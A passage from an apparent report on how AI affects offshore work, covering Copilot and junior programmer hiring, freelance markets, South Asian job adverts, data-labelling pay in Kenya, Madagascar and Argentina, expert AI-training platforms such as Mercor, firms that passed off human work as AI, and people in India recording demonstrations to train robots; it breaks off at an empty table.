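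Some companies may still be bringing jobs home, as Powergen did, despite the net fall, just as jobs could have moved offshore despite the net growth in Ozimek's test of Blinder's forecast. But the number of jobs returning would have to be small compared with the number lost, or employment in these occupations would not be falling.

Spending may be returning to clients' home countries even where jobs are not. Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, blames weak hiring in India partly on the rising cost of AI and data centres. This shift would occur if, for example, an American client now spent on computing at home what it once spent on programmers in Bangalore.

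## Whose hiring falls when firms and clients adopt AI?

A company's headcount can fall because of AI, a weak economy or a lost contract. To help separate these causes, researchers compare companies, clients or occupations that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. They find that companies hire fewer beginners after giving their programmers AI, and that clients offer less freelance work in the areas AI handles well. It is harder to tell whether workers in poorer countries lose more of this work than workers in rich ones.

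### Companies that adopted GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about a company's existing software. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research study how Copilot affected hiring at 5,414 multinationals based in the Americas and Europe. These firms employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of American programmers. Microsoft owns GitHub, so Dillon's employer has a stake in the results, but the connection gave the researchers exact records of who bought Copilot and when.

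Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then slowed sharply before they had the tool. Buyers' technical hiring fell by 10% relative to other firms, which could suggest that AI destroys jobs, but their technical workforce grew by 7%, which could suggest that it creates them.

Raymond and Dillon relied instead on the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already used GitHub's software for storing and managing code. Before GitHub launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023, each firm had agreed a regular date for reviewing its contract for that software. Buying a new tool was easier at a review, because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers who had to approve it were already meeting. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, for a reason unrelated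 to their hiring plans.

A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been about five times the average. The exact calculation uses quarterly figures in log points, a unit in which small changes are close to percentages:

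**effect of Copilot = effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on adoption = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340**

This is a fall of 29%, or from roughly 55 technical hires a quarter to 39 at an average firm.

The 29% estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the true effect could be zero. The 7.6% fall after a review is better supported. Reviews had no clear effect on technical hiring before Copilot existed, and the later reviews did not reduce hiring of accountants, as a general hiring freeze would have.

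Departures did not clearly rise, which suggests that firms adjusted by hiring less rather than by laying off staff. The average firm had 823 technical workers and made about 16 fewer hires in the year after a review, a drop too small to show clearly in its headcount.

### Beginners who mostly write code

Hiring fell mainly for junior workers in coding-heavy jobs. At firms that a review prompted to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, though the 95% interval runs from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%. Junior hiring did not fall in roles with less coding, such as infrastructure and cybersecurity. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduces this share to 52%.

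Hiring of experienced software engineers did not clearly change, but firms became choosier. After a review, the experienced engineers they hired had graduated 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher.

Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior programmers do separate tasks that someone else can specify, assign and check. Experienced engineers combine coding with design and judgement, and may now use Copilot for work they would once have given to a junior colleague.

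These results fit poorly with the more hopeful theories about AI that advises people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that novices gained most from such advice, but firms may still want fewer novices. Ide and Talamàs predict that AI which can only advise will benefit the least knowledgeable workers. Copilot mostly gave advice during this period, yet demand for beginners fell. This is not an exact test of the prediction, because Raymond and Dillon have no wage data and Ide and Talamàs assume that everyone finds work somewhere.

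Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of that decline, depending on how many of the firms that adopted it reacted like those in the estimate. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain much of the rest.

### India or headquarters?

If offshore teams do more of the coding that is easy to specify, Copilot should hurt them more than their colleagues at headquarters. Baldwin would expect the opposite, because AI can help a distant engineer understand unfamiliar code and communicate with the rest of the team. Raymond and Dillon tested these predictions on the 4,509 firms that employed anyone in India. The table shows the effect of a contract review after four quarters.

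| | India | Headquarters country |
|---|---|---|
| Change in technical hiring, in log points | −0.060 | −0.029 |
| Standard error | 0.189 | 0.054 |
| 95% interval, in log points | −0.43 to +0.31 | −0.13 to +0.08 |
| The same interval, in percent | −35% to +36% | −13% to +8% |
| Change in the chance of hiring anyone in a quarter | +2.9 points | +1.6 points |

The interval for India (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from an average fall of about 35% in the year after a review to an average rise of about 36%. That range is consistent with a severe cut in India, a large shift of hiring towards India, or no effect.

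Even this range understates the uncertainty about the effect of Copilot itself, because most firms did not change their decision because of a review. Dividing by the same 0.215 as before gives a range from a fall of 86% to a fourfold increase, which includes almost every serious prediction about offshore programming.

Raymond and Dillon say that the estimates, if anything, point to a larger slowdown in India. But the −0.060 estimate covers only quarters in which a firm hired at least one technical worker there, which leaves 2,368 firms. Firms became slightly more likely to hire anyone in India, though this too could be due to chance. If reviews led some firms to make a first hire or two in India, those small numbers would pull down the average and look like a slowdown.

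The test also misses much of the offshore industry. Contractors such as TCS and Infosys have their headquarters in India, so they are not in the sample. If a bank cancelled a contract with TCS, India would lose jobs, but the bank's own hiring there would not change. The India estimates also combine junior and experienced workers, although junior coders are most likely to show an effect.

The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. More autonomous coding agents reached large companies later, with Anthropic launching a business version of Claude Code in August 2025 and its competitor Cursor following in October. These agents can take on whole tasks, so they could replace more of the work of both beginners and experienced engineers.

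### Demand for freelancers

Online freelancing is a better place to study workers in poorer countries, because they do much of the work and most clients are in rich countries.

Özge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job posts on a leading platform. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises their results. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

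Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers instead of job posts and found that those in occupations affected by generative AI lost work and earnings. Experience and good ratings did not protect them, and there is some evidence that the best freelancers lost the most.

Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelancers fell most sharply for short jobs that AI could do, such as small writing and translation tasks. In fields where AI helps workers more than it replaces them, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. This resembles the split between junior and experienced programmers at large companies.

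The losses have continued to grow. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracked 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, translators, whose work was the most exposed to AI, won about 7% fewer contracts relative to freelancers whose work AI hardly affects. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%.

These figures probably understate the damage because they exclude people who closed their accounts before March 2026. The sample also excludes anyone who had no contracts in 2022, so it cannot show how newcomers fared. The 21% fall in job posts, by contrast, measures the change in how much work clients offered to everyone.

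Siddiq and Zhang also found that in exposed fields, clients' choice of freelancer came to depend less on qualifications, past ratings and self-descriptions, and slightly more on price. Work shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. As Baldwin would expect, this could favour poorer countries, where freelancers usually charge less.

Siddiq and Zhang do not report results by country, but Betai and Chen do, and they found a clear loss of contracts only in developing countries. Clients may be choosing cheaper freelancers within each country while giving AI the simple tasks they used to send abroad.

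### Applications written by AI

AI also affects how freelancers compete for the jobs that remain. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal and a price. Before tools like ChatGPT, a proposal clearly tailored to the job improved a coder's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring a proposal took time, and coders who took the time were more likely to finish the job successfully. Once AI could write the proposals, tailoring no longer predicted whether a coder would finish successfully, and clients were much less willing to pay extra for a coder who sent a tailored proposal.

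Clients had few other ways to judge an applicant. Ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. They then simulated the earlier market without written proposals, to isolate this effect from everything else AI might do:

| Outcome | Change without useful proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of coders | −19% |
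| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Share of posted jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |

AI-written proposals reduce hiring only slightly and mainly change who gets hired. Able coders lose work because they tend to charge more and can no longer show that they are worth the higher price.

AI adoption could help or hurt poorer countries. Low bids win more often, and freelancers in poorer countries can usually afford to bid less. But an excellent programmer in Dhaka loses one of her few ways to persuade a stranger in Chicago to pay more than the lowest price. AI may make workers abroad look more like American ones, as in Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade's experiment, but that doesn't help those who used to stand out.

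### What Bangladeshi freelancers say

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in the summer of 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of the 16 thought it threatened someone else: beginners, people doing basic tasks, or people in another field. A web developer, for example, worried about graphic designers and writers.

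Some freelancers described how AI lowers prices. Sajjad Hossain said his community of freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then design templates and AI. Israt Jahan said clients who offered her less money told her, "I can do this with AI, too," an argument a client can make without trying AI.

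Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the work looks easier and everyone gets paid less for it. None of the freelancers said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and only three described price pressure directly. Most of the 30 were students, whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups.

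Evidence from whole markets is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings fell but their prices did not change significantly, and Betai and Chen found that clients who kept hiring paid more per job. Both findings could be consistent with Hasan's account if the price of a simple logo fell while clients stopped buying many simple jobs.

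The interviews also show how work can return without creating jobs. When a client in a rich country makes their own logo instead of hiring someone in Bangladesh, the task returns but very little labour comes with it. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. Fifteen minutes is about 1% of three eight-hour days.

Clients are more likely to keep sending harder work abroad. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. They need a fairly senior developer to finish it, so a beginner in Dhaka gains nothing from this work. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that losing work can also stop freelancers from improving, because people under pressure to earn have little time to learn a skill properly. If so, fewer of today's beginners will become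 the senior developers clients still need.

### Job adverts in South Asia

Adverts for ordinary jobs cover many more people than freelance platforms do. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) uses adverts from South Asia, the vast majority of them in India, to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. The database contains 28 million adverts from 2020 to 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*

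Adverts for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to adverts for machine operators, whose work AI hardly affects. Adverts for software developers, accountants and proofreaders also fell by this measure. Those for lawyers, teachers and architects did not, although AI can do many of their tasks, because these jobs still depend on personal responsibility and contact with people. The South Asian Herald reports that the relative fall across all the occupations most exposed to AI was about 20%.

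The fall is relative, as adverts in the most exposed occupations with the least need for people still grew by 41% on average, compared with 96% in the least exposed. A boom in Indian factories could widen the gap in adverts between call-centre agents and machine operators even if AI had no effect. Many of the adverts are for jobs serving Indian customers, so they are imperfect evidence about offshore work.

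An earlier study, *AI and services-led growth*, avoids some of these problems by comparing employers within India. It uses adverts from the country's largest jobs website and finds that employers with more demand for AI skills advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay. The effect was strongest for managers and professionals doing non-routine work, which does not fit the idea that AI replaces routine work first. However, the data go back to 2016, so they partly concern older kinds of AI.

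Offshore work can grow even when hiring slows. Franziska Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, points out that adverts for BPO jobs fell relative to other adverts while India's exports of computer services surged. Her slides, *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), describe the losses as falling on younger, fairly well-educated workers. Foreign clients appear to be buying more from India while Indian employers need fewer new workers. However, computer services include much more than BPO, and export revenue can rise through higher prices as well as more work.

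AI also creates jobs for people who know how to build or use it. The share of South Asian job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, and these jobs paid 28% more. The adverts over-represent well-paid office jobs in cities, so the share across the whole economy must be much lower. Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026) reports that adverts in high-income countries were more than five times as likely to mention AI skills as those in middle-income countries. Many of the new jobs may therefore be in countries where people who lose routine offshore jobs cannot work.

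### How the three views compare

Most of this evidence favours the view that AI replaces offshore workers, but the strength of the support varies.

| Evidence | View it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring at firms with Copilot | AI replaces workers | Moderately, for beginners' coding in any country |
| Hiring in India at the same firms | None | The estimates are too imprecise |
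| Fewer freelance jobs and contracts | AI replaces offshore workers | Fairly strongly, for short and simple tasks |
| More work for cheaper freelancers | AI sends more work abroad | Weakly, without results by country |
| AI-written applications | AI sends more work abroad | Very weakly, because able workers abroad may lose |
| Interviews in Bangladesh | AI replaces offshore workers | Weakly, with only 30 people |
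| Job adverts in South Asia | AI replaces offshore workers | Moderately, for call centres and routine office work |
| Growth in India's computer-services exports | AI sends more work abroad | Weakly, and with fewer new jobs than before |

The freelance market lends some support to the view that the outcome depends on how capable AI is, because AI does the simple tasks there and clients still pay people for the harder ones. But this view fits the evidence on beginners poorly. Ide and Talamàs expect advanced AI to make less knowledgeable workers abroad more attractive, but so far both large companies and freelance clients have responded to AI by hiring fewer novices.

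## Who labels data and checks AI outputs, and where

AI has reduced hiring of beginners but created jobs in data labelling. Companies have sent much of this work to countries such as Kenya, Madagascar, India and the Philippines. More recently, AI developers have also been hiring doctors, lawyers and other professionals, most of them apparently in the United States, for up to $400 an hour. Most of these professionals do tasks that labellers abroad never did, so most of this work has not moved back from poorer countries. There are also fewer of these professionals than their recruiters' figures suggest.

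### From a recording to a finished model

Suppose a company wants an AI agent that can answer complaints about refused insurance claims. It starts with a recording of an angry customer.

1. **Collection.** The company gathers real calls, or pays people to record their voices if it has too few.
2. **Instructions.** Its staff write guidelines for the labellers, including how to tell an angry caller from a worried one.
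3. **Labelling.** One worker types out the call, and another marks the caller's mood and any background noise.
4. **Cross-checking.** Other workers label the same call, and a reviewer settles disagreements.
5. **Ranking.** Once the model can write replies, workers compare several replies to the same complaint and put them in order. The model learns to produce the kind they prefer.
6. **Expert tasks.** An insurance lawyer writes a difficult case and a marking scheme, which might give a point for citing the right clause of the policy.
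7. **Testing.** People score the finished model with such marking schemes and try to provoke it into harmful answers.

In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) calls the work before and during training "preparation" and the checking of a model's output "verification". She adds "impersonation", in which a person steps in when an AI system cannot do a task, or replaces the system entirely.

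Cheap labour suits this work partly because workers' labels can be checked against each other. If each worker labels 90% of calls correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three workers will be right 97.2% of the time. Three workers at $3 an hour each cost $9 an hour, less than one at $12. But taking the majority answer helps little if all three make the same mistake, as they might if none of them knows insurance law. The company then needs a lawyer. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2024) that using lawyers for this work was "a crazy use of legal hours".

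### Between the developer and the worker

AI developers usually hire a contractor to find and manage the labellers. OpenAI, for example, hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company whose staff in Kenya read disturbing text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. A 2023 TIME investigation, described in McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages*, reported that they earned as little as $1.32 an hour.

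Tubaro describes French start-ups that hire small companies in Madagascar, sometimes through more experienced contractors in North Africa that manage the work. Some Madagascan workers pass tasks on to family and friends. Other labellers sign up with an online platform, which treats them as self-employed.

Data workers are hard to count. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found that data work often takes place inside companies that describe themselves as call centres. A worker's job title may be "customer service representative" even if they also label data and remove harmful posts. National statistics may therefore count some data-labelling jobs as call-centre jobs, and the number of people who answer calls could have fallen more than the statistics show.

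The location of online work is also hard to determine. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some workers disguise their location and keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one.

### Pay and conditions in Africa

Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 companies in African data work. Ten currently operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. Most clients are in North America and Europe. Six of the 17 companies have their headquarters in Africa.

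The researchers also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. (The paper gives a total of 42, which leaves out five people who earned less than $100.) The most common answer was $251–500, or about $1.40 to $2.80 an hour for someone working 22 eight-hour days a month. Most respondents worked longer days.

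Fifteen of 63 workers had contracts of less than three months, 14 of them at Sama, and seven had no contract. More than four in five complained of low pay, emotional stress and fear of reprisal for speaking up. One content moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes.

The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist, but it cannot show how common they are among African labellers. A union of content moderators distributed it, and five of the paper's eight authors belong to the union. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were unemployed, so many were describing jobs they had already lost. All but three were content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove, and only 21 labelled data.

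Labellers elsewhere give similar accounts. Ephantus Kanyugi, from Kenya, told the news agency AFP about spending days looking at images of dead bodies without any mental health support, according to Casilli's *New Report by AFP*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for the platform Outlier and its competitors. Interviewees said Outlier mostly did not pay them for training and meetings. Unpaid hours can make an advertised rate misleading. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 20 hours but spends another five in unpaid training earns $12 an hour.

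Sama calls itself an "ethical AI company". Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, described a "culture of fear" there but said managers had responded to its findings and promised improvements. Pidoux and colleagues take workers' continuing protests and legal cases as a sign that the problems persist.

### Argentina and Madagascar

Data work means different things to workers in different countries. Tubaro compares Argentina, where people label data through platforms for mostly American clients, with Madagascar, where data workers work for local companies with mostly French clients.

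Many Argentine labellers are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who have another job. They label data in their spare time because it pays in dollars, which hold their value better than pesos. Their main employers provide the pension and sick pay that the platforms do not, so Tubaro regards the platforms as free riders on the Argentine economy.

Home internet is too expensive for most people in Madagascar to do this work from home, so companies provide an office and computers. Nine in ten workers are under 35 and three-quarters have a degree. Pay is low enough that many still live with their parents. Many hope the job will lead to something better, but it rarely does, because French clients keep control of the more skilled stages and graduates remain in routine work. This counts against Ide and Talamàs's theory, in which some of the most knowledgeable people abroad move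 up to solving problems.

### Doctors, lawyers and basketball fans

As AI systems improved, developers needed people who could recognise a subtly wrong diagnosis or a badly drafted contract. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits them for AI developers. Its competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates.

Mercor's contractors might ask a model for a legal brief or a financial memo and grade the result with a detailed marking scheme (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Some of the work requires no professional background. Katie Williams, who had worked in news and social media, described what happened in videos and rated AI-made videos. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," she told The Wall Street Journal. gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the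 (White Collar) Gig Economy?* mentions a job that offered basketball fans $45–70 an hour to watch games and judge an AI system's comments.

Specialists earn much more than beginners without special expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for lawyers in October. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that professionals could earn $100 an hour or more on AI training platforms in November. Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* cites figures from the recruiter HireArt that put pay for American beginners without such expertise at $12.50 to $15.50 an hour.

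| Work | Where | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading disturbing text for OpenAI | Kenya | From $1.32, reported in 2023 |
| Mainly content moderation, most common pay band | Mostly Kenya | About $1.40–2.80, converted from monthly pay |
| General AI training, beginners | United States | $12.50–15.50 |
| Mercor's average contractor | Mostly United States | $86 |
| Mercor's medical experts | US clinical experience required | $130–180 |
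| Lawyers | Not stated | Up to $400 advertised |

Most of the higher figures are advertised rates, which do not show how many hours of work people get. Mercor's advertised rates start at $10 an hour, for bilingual workers. Many people abroad speak two languages, so Mercor may have little reason to pay more.

### How many experts are there?

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive announced that investors had valued the company at $20 billion and wrote that more than five million experts in its network were "getting paid" to train AI (Foody, 2026). Far fewer can be earning a significant amount, since Sacra, an investment-research company, puts Mercor's active contractors at a little over 30,000 a week.

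Mercor's revenue gives a way to check. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Companies that develop AI models paid about 91% of that. A Chinese account of the same documents, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, adds that June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year and that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. The amount of full-time work is roughly:

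**full-time jobs = yearly revenue × share paid to workers ÷ (hourly pay × 2,000 hours)**

Revenue of $2 billion and average pay of $86 an hour work out to about 7,750 full-time jobs. That would be about ten hours a week each for 30,000 people, but only about three hours a year each for five million, so the five million probably includes everyone who has signed up.

Weinberg and Hornstein report that Handshake's AI-training revenue has reached nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January. If Handshake pays workers the same share of revenue and the same rate as Mercor, the two companies together provide about 11,600 full-time jobs. This estimate leaves out Surge AI and Scale AI, and it would double if average pay were half as high. Even so, the total is small compared with the 106,000 customer service jobs the United States has lost since 2023.

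Mercor told Fortune that 80% of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States. The work is part-time and temporary, and it goes mostly to people who already have valuable skills, so an American who loses a call-centre job is unlikely to qualify for much of it.

### Replaced or added?

The experts count as a return of work only if they are doing tasks that people abroad did before. Ranking is the clearest example. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* says that developers first hired people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, at about $1 an hour, to rank a model's answers. For complex subjects, they later hired doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates at $50–100 an hour. A doctor who ranks answers to medical questions may well be doing a better version of a task that someone in Nairobi used to do.

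There is also some evidence that developers need fewer low-paid generalists. GenZ News' *Companies like Scale AI are replacing low-cost data labelers* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that labelling companies were moving from cheap workers, often in Africa and Asia, to well-paid specialists. Experts are displacing generalists, according to Briefly, though its source, HireArt, recruits workers and may benefit from demand for expensive ones.

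Writing a hard legal problem and its marking scheme, however, is mostly new work, because developers had little use for such problems until their models could attempt them. Expert work like this is also difficult to do from abroad. One of Mercor's advertisements, *Medical Expert*, asked for at least two years of clinical practice in the United States, which excludes nearly every doctor in Manila, however little they charge. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's terms, the costs of distance outweigh the savings from lower wages.

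The amounts paid also suggest that developers bought most of the expert work in addition to the work they already bought. On the assumptions above, Mercor and Handshake pay their contractors about $2 billion a year. That would employ about 350,000 full-time workers at $2.84 an hour, the top of the most common pay band in the African survey. If developers had paid for the experts entirely by cutting offshore labelling at that wage, the loss of that many jobs would be hard to miss.

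A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official count of Africa's data workers, and Tubaro notes that standard economic statistics do not define data work well enough to measure it. She cites a 2021 International Labour Organization finding that the share of data work done in middle- and lower-income countries was rising, and writes that French demand is still moving to Madagascar and its neighbours. That continuing move suggests that ordinary labelling remains abroad.

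Spending is a poor guide to where most of the hours are worked. If a developer spent 90% of its labelling wages on American experts at $86 an hour and 10% on workers in Nairobi at $2.84, the workers in Nairobi would still do 77% of the hours. Most of the labour could therefore stay in poorer countries even if a large share of the money shifted to the United States.

### When AI does the labelling

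AI can also replace the labellers. In 2022, Anthropic trained a model with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model, instead of people, judged which answers were less harmful by following a short list of written principles. People still judged how helpful the answers were.

With the same approach, an expert can write a marking scheme once and a model can use it to grade thousands of answers. This saves the most labour on large volumes of simple judgements, the work that companies sent abroad. It also makes experts more productive, which may help explain why developers will pay them $400 an hour.

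Developers also let AI agents practise in simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an accounting program, where software can check whether the agent has recorded an invoice correctly. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had recreated hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback for some tasks, according to 茄子's article. People must still build the environments and decide what counts as success, so the jobs may move from labellers to programmers. The method is less suited to our insurance complaint, because software cannot easily check whether a reply was fair.

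Some labellers already use AI models to do part of their work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes workers who swap advice on WhatsApp about how to do this. The client then pays a person for a label that a machine produced. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, quotes one worker who expects to be "replaced [by AI] eventually anyway" and sees no reason to turn the money down.

### Workers behind automatic products

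Some companies have sold human work as AI. Presto Automation, a Californian company, told investors that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for people to take orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), software turned the customer's words into text, a human agent (often in the Philippines or India) read the text and entered the order, and the software then read out a confirmation.

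Agents entered every order in the version that Presto launched with its own technology in September 2022, and about 70% of orders in an improved version that it began testing in June 2023. Presto had reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered by someone in Manila could still count as automatic. In January 2023, one executive warned internally that AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, and The D&O Diary reports that it paid no civil penalty.

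Restaurant staff normally take these orders, so Presto's system was largely a form of offshoring. The speech software made it possible, much as Baldwin would expect, because the customer never heard the agent's accent or had to wait for a phone connection. Such a service could still make financial sense. At the invented prices used in the earlier cost calculation, it would cost $2.50 a case if people abroad handled every case and $1.90 if they handled 70%, compared with $8 for a worker at home. Almost all of the saving comes from lower wages.

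The 70% figure may have overstated how much help the AI needed. Presto's chief executive thought agents stepped in too often, which kept the AI from learning from unusual orders, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. The company then introduced a version without overseas agents. When the AI failed, it passed the order to someone in the restaurant, according to Restaurant Dive. A little of the work therefore returned to the United States as an extra duty for existing restaurant staff.

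Nate, a shopping app, promised to complete online purchases with AI. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The office alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered purchases by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million. When a natural disaster in the Philippines delayed orders in October 2021, he allegedly had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to PhilSTAR Life. He has pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled a hearing for November 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026).

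These cases show why it matters whether an automation rate counts everyone who worked on the task, in every country. They also make employment figures harder to interpret. If a restaurant needs fewer order-takers because of a system like Presto's, the loss looks like automation in American statistics, while the agents in Manila appear as growth in Philippine outsourcing. Some of the jobs AI seems to destroy in rich countries may therefore have moved to hidden workers abroad, where they are counted among the jobs it seems to spare.

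Two cases that attracted regulators do not show how common it is for companies to pass off human work as AI. Both date from a time when AI was much weaker, and companies now have less need to fake it. That threatens the jobs of the human agents, which existed only because the software could not yet take an order or buy a pair of shoes by itself.

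## Robots trained and operated by workers abroad

Presto's agents in Manila could serve American drivers because they only had to read and type. Companies now pay people in India, the Philippines and elsewhere to teach robots physical tasks that seemed to need someone in the room, such as stacking a fridge or folding a towel. A Japanese company also has people in Manila operate its drink-stacking robots in Tokyo when they get stuck. Most of the teaching is new work that nobody in a rich country did before. Operating the stuck robots is harder to classify, because shop staff in Japan used to stack the drinks.

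### How a person teaches a robot

Robot developers pay people to demonstrate tasks because they need data on how hands move. Language models were trained on text that people had already written, but no comparable record of hand movements existed.

One method is teleoperation. The operator may wear a headset and hold controllers, or move one mechanical arm by hand while a matching arm on the robot follows it. The recording contains the robot's camera footage and joint movements at each moment, which is the data a developer wants. But every operator needs a robot, and the work is slow. Xinhua Silk Road describes a trainer at a Chinese centre who gets about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day. Even simple movements often take hundreds or thousands of repetitions.

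People can also do the task without a robot, by using a copy of its claws. At Objectways, a data company in the southern Indian town of Karur, young men wear cameras on their heads and use such claws to screw lids on and off dozens of kinds of bottle, about 100 times over, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026).

The cheapest method is to film a person's bare hands with a head-mounted camera. The industry calls this footage "egocentric" data, and it is also the most varied because it can come from any kitchen or factory. But a human hand differs from a robot's, and video doesn't show how hard the hand is squeezing. Software has to estimate the hand's position in each frame and translate it into a movement the robot can make. Some companies also put motion sensors on the person's wrists, hands and legs.

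The developer then trains a model on pairs of records: what the camera saw, and what the person did next. The model predicts the next movement, and training adjusts it to reduce the error:

**training error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²**

Small mistakes add up when a robot copies people in this way. Suppose a task takes 100 small movements, and each has a 99% chance of leaving the robot in a situation that its recordings cover. The robot will get through all 100 only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Recordings of people stacking upright cans are little help once a can has rolled over. Developers therefore especially want recordings of people correcting mistakes, and workers who step in when robots already in use fail produce these all day.

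Nobody knows whether enough recordings will produce a robot that can work anywhere. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the news site Rest of World that the idea was not crazy, "just very unproven".

### Who makes the recordings

Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai, straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. She earns 250 rupees, just over $2, for an hour of video, according to *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn. An app sounds an alarm when her hands leave the picture. She sends the recordings to Objectways, which also films in mock apartments. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, folds towels there and records about six hours of footage a day in some 90 four-minute videos. After several thousand hours of filming, the company changes the wallpaper to vary the footage for its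 clients.

Some people have little choice about recording footage to train robots. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a Karur textile factory six days a week for $90 a month, had worn a camera at work three times before NPR's reporter told her what the footage was for. Market vendors in Bengaluru knew more. Several said the company that paid them to wear headbands had told them robots might eventually do their work, according to Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026).

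MIT Technology Review reports that the Californian company Micro1 has hired thousands of people in more than 50 countries to film themselves doing chores. It pays them around $15 an hour, according to Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*. Tesla offered much higher pay in the United States for people to train its humanoid robots in motion-capture suits, according to Rogelberg's *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (2024).

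| Work | Where | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
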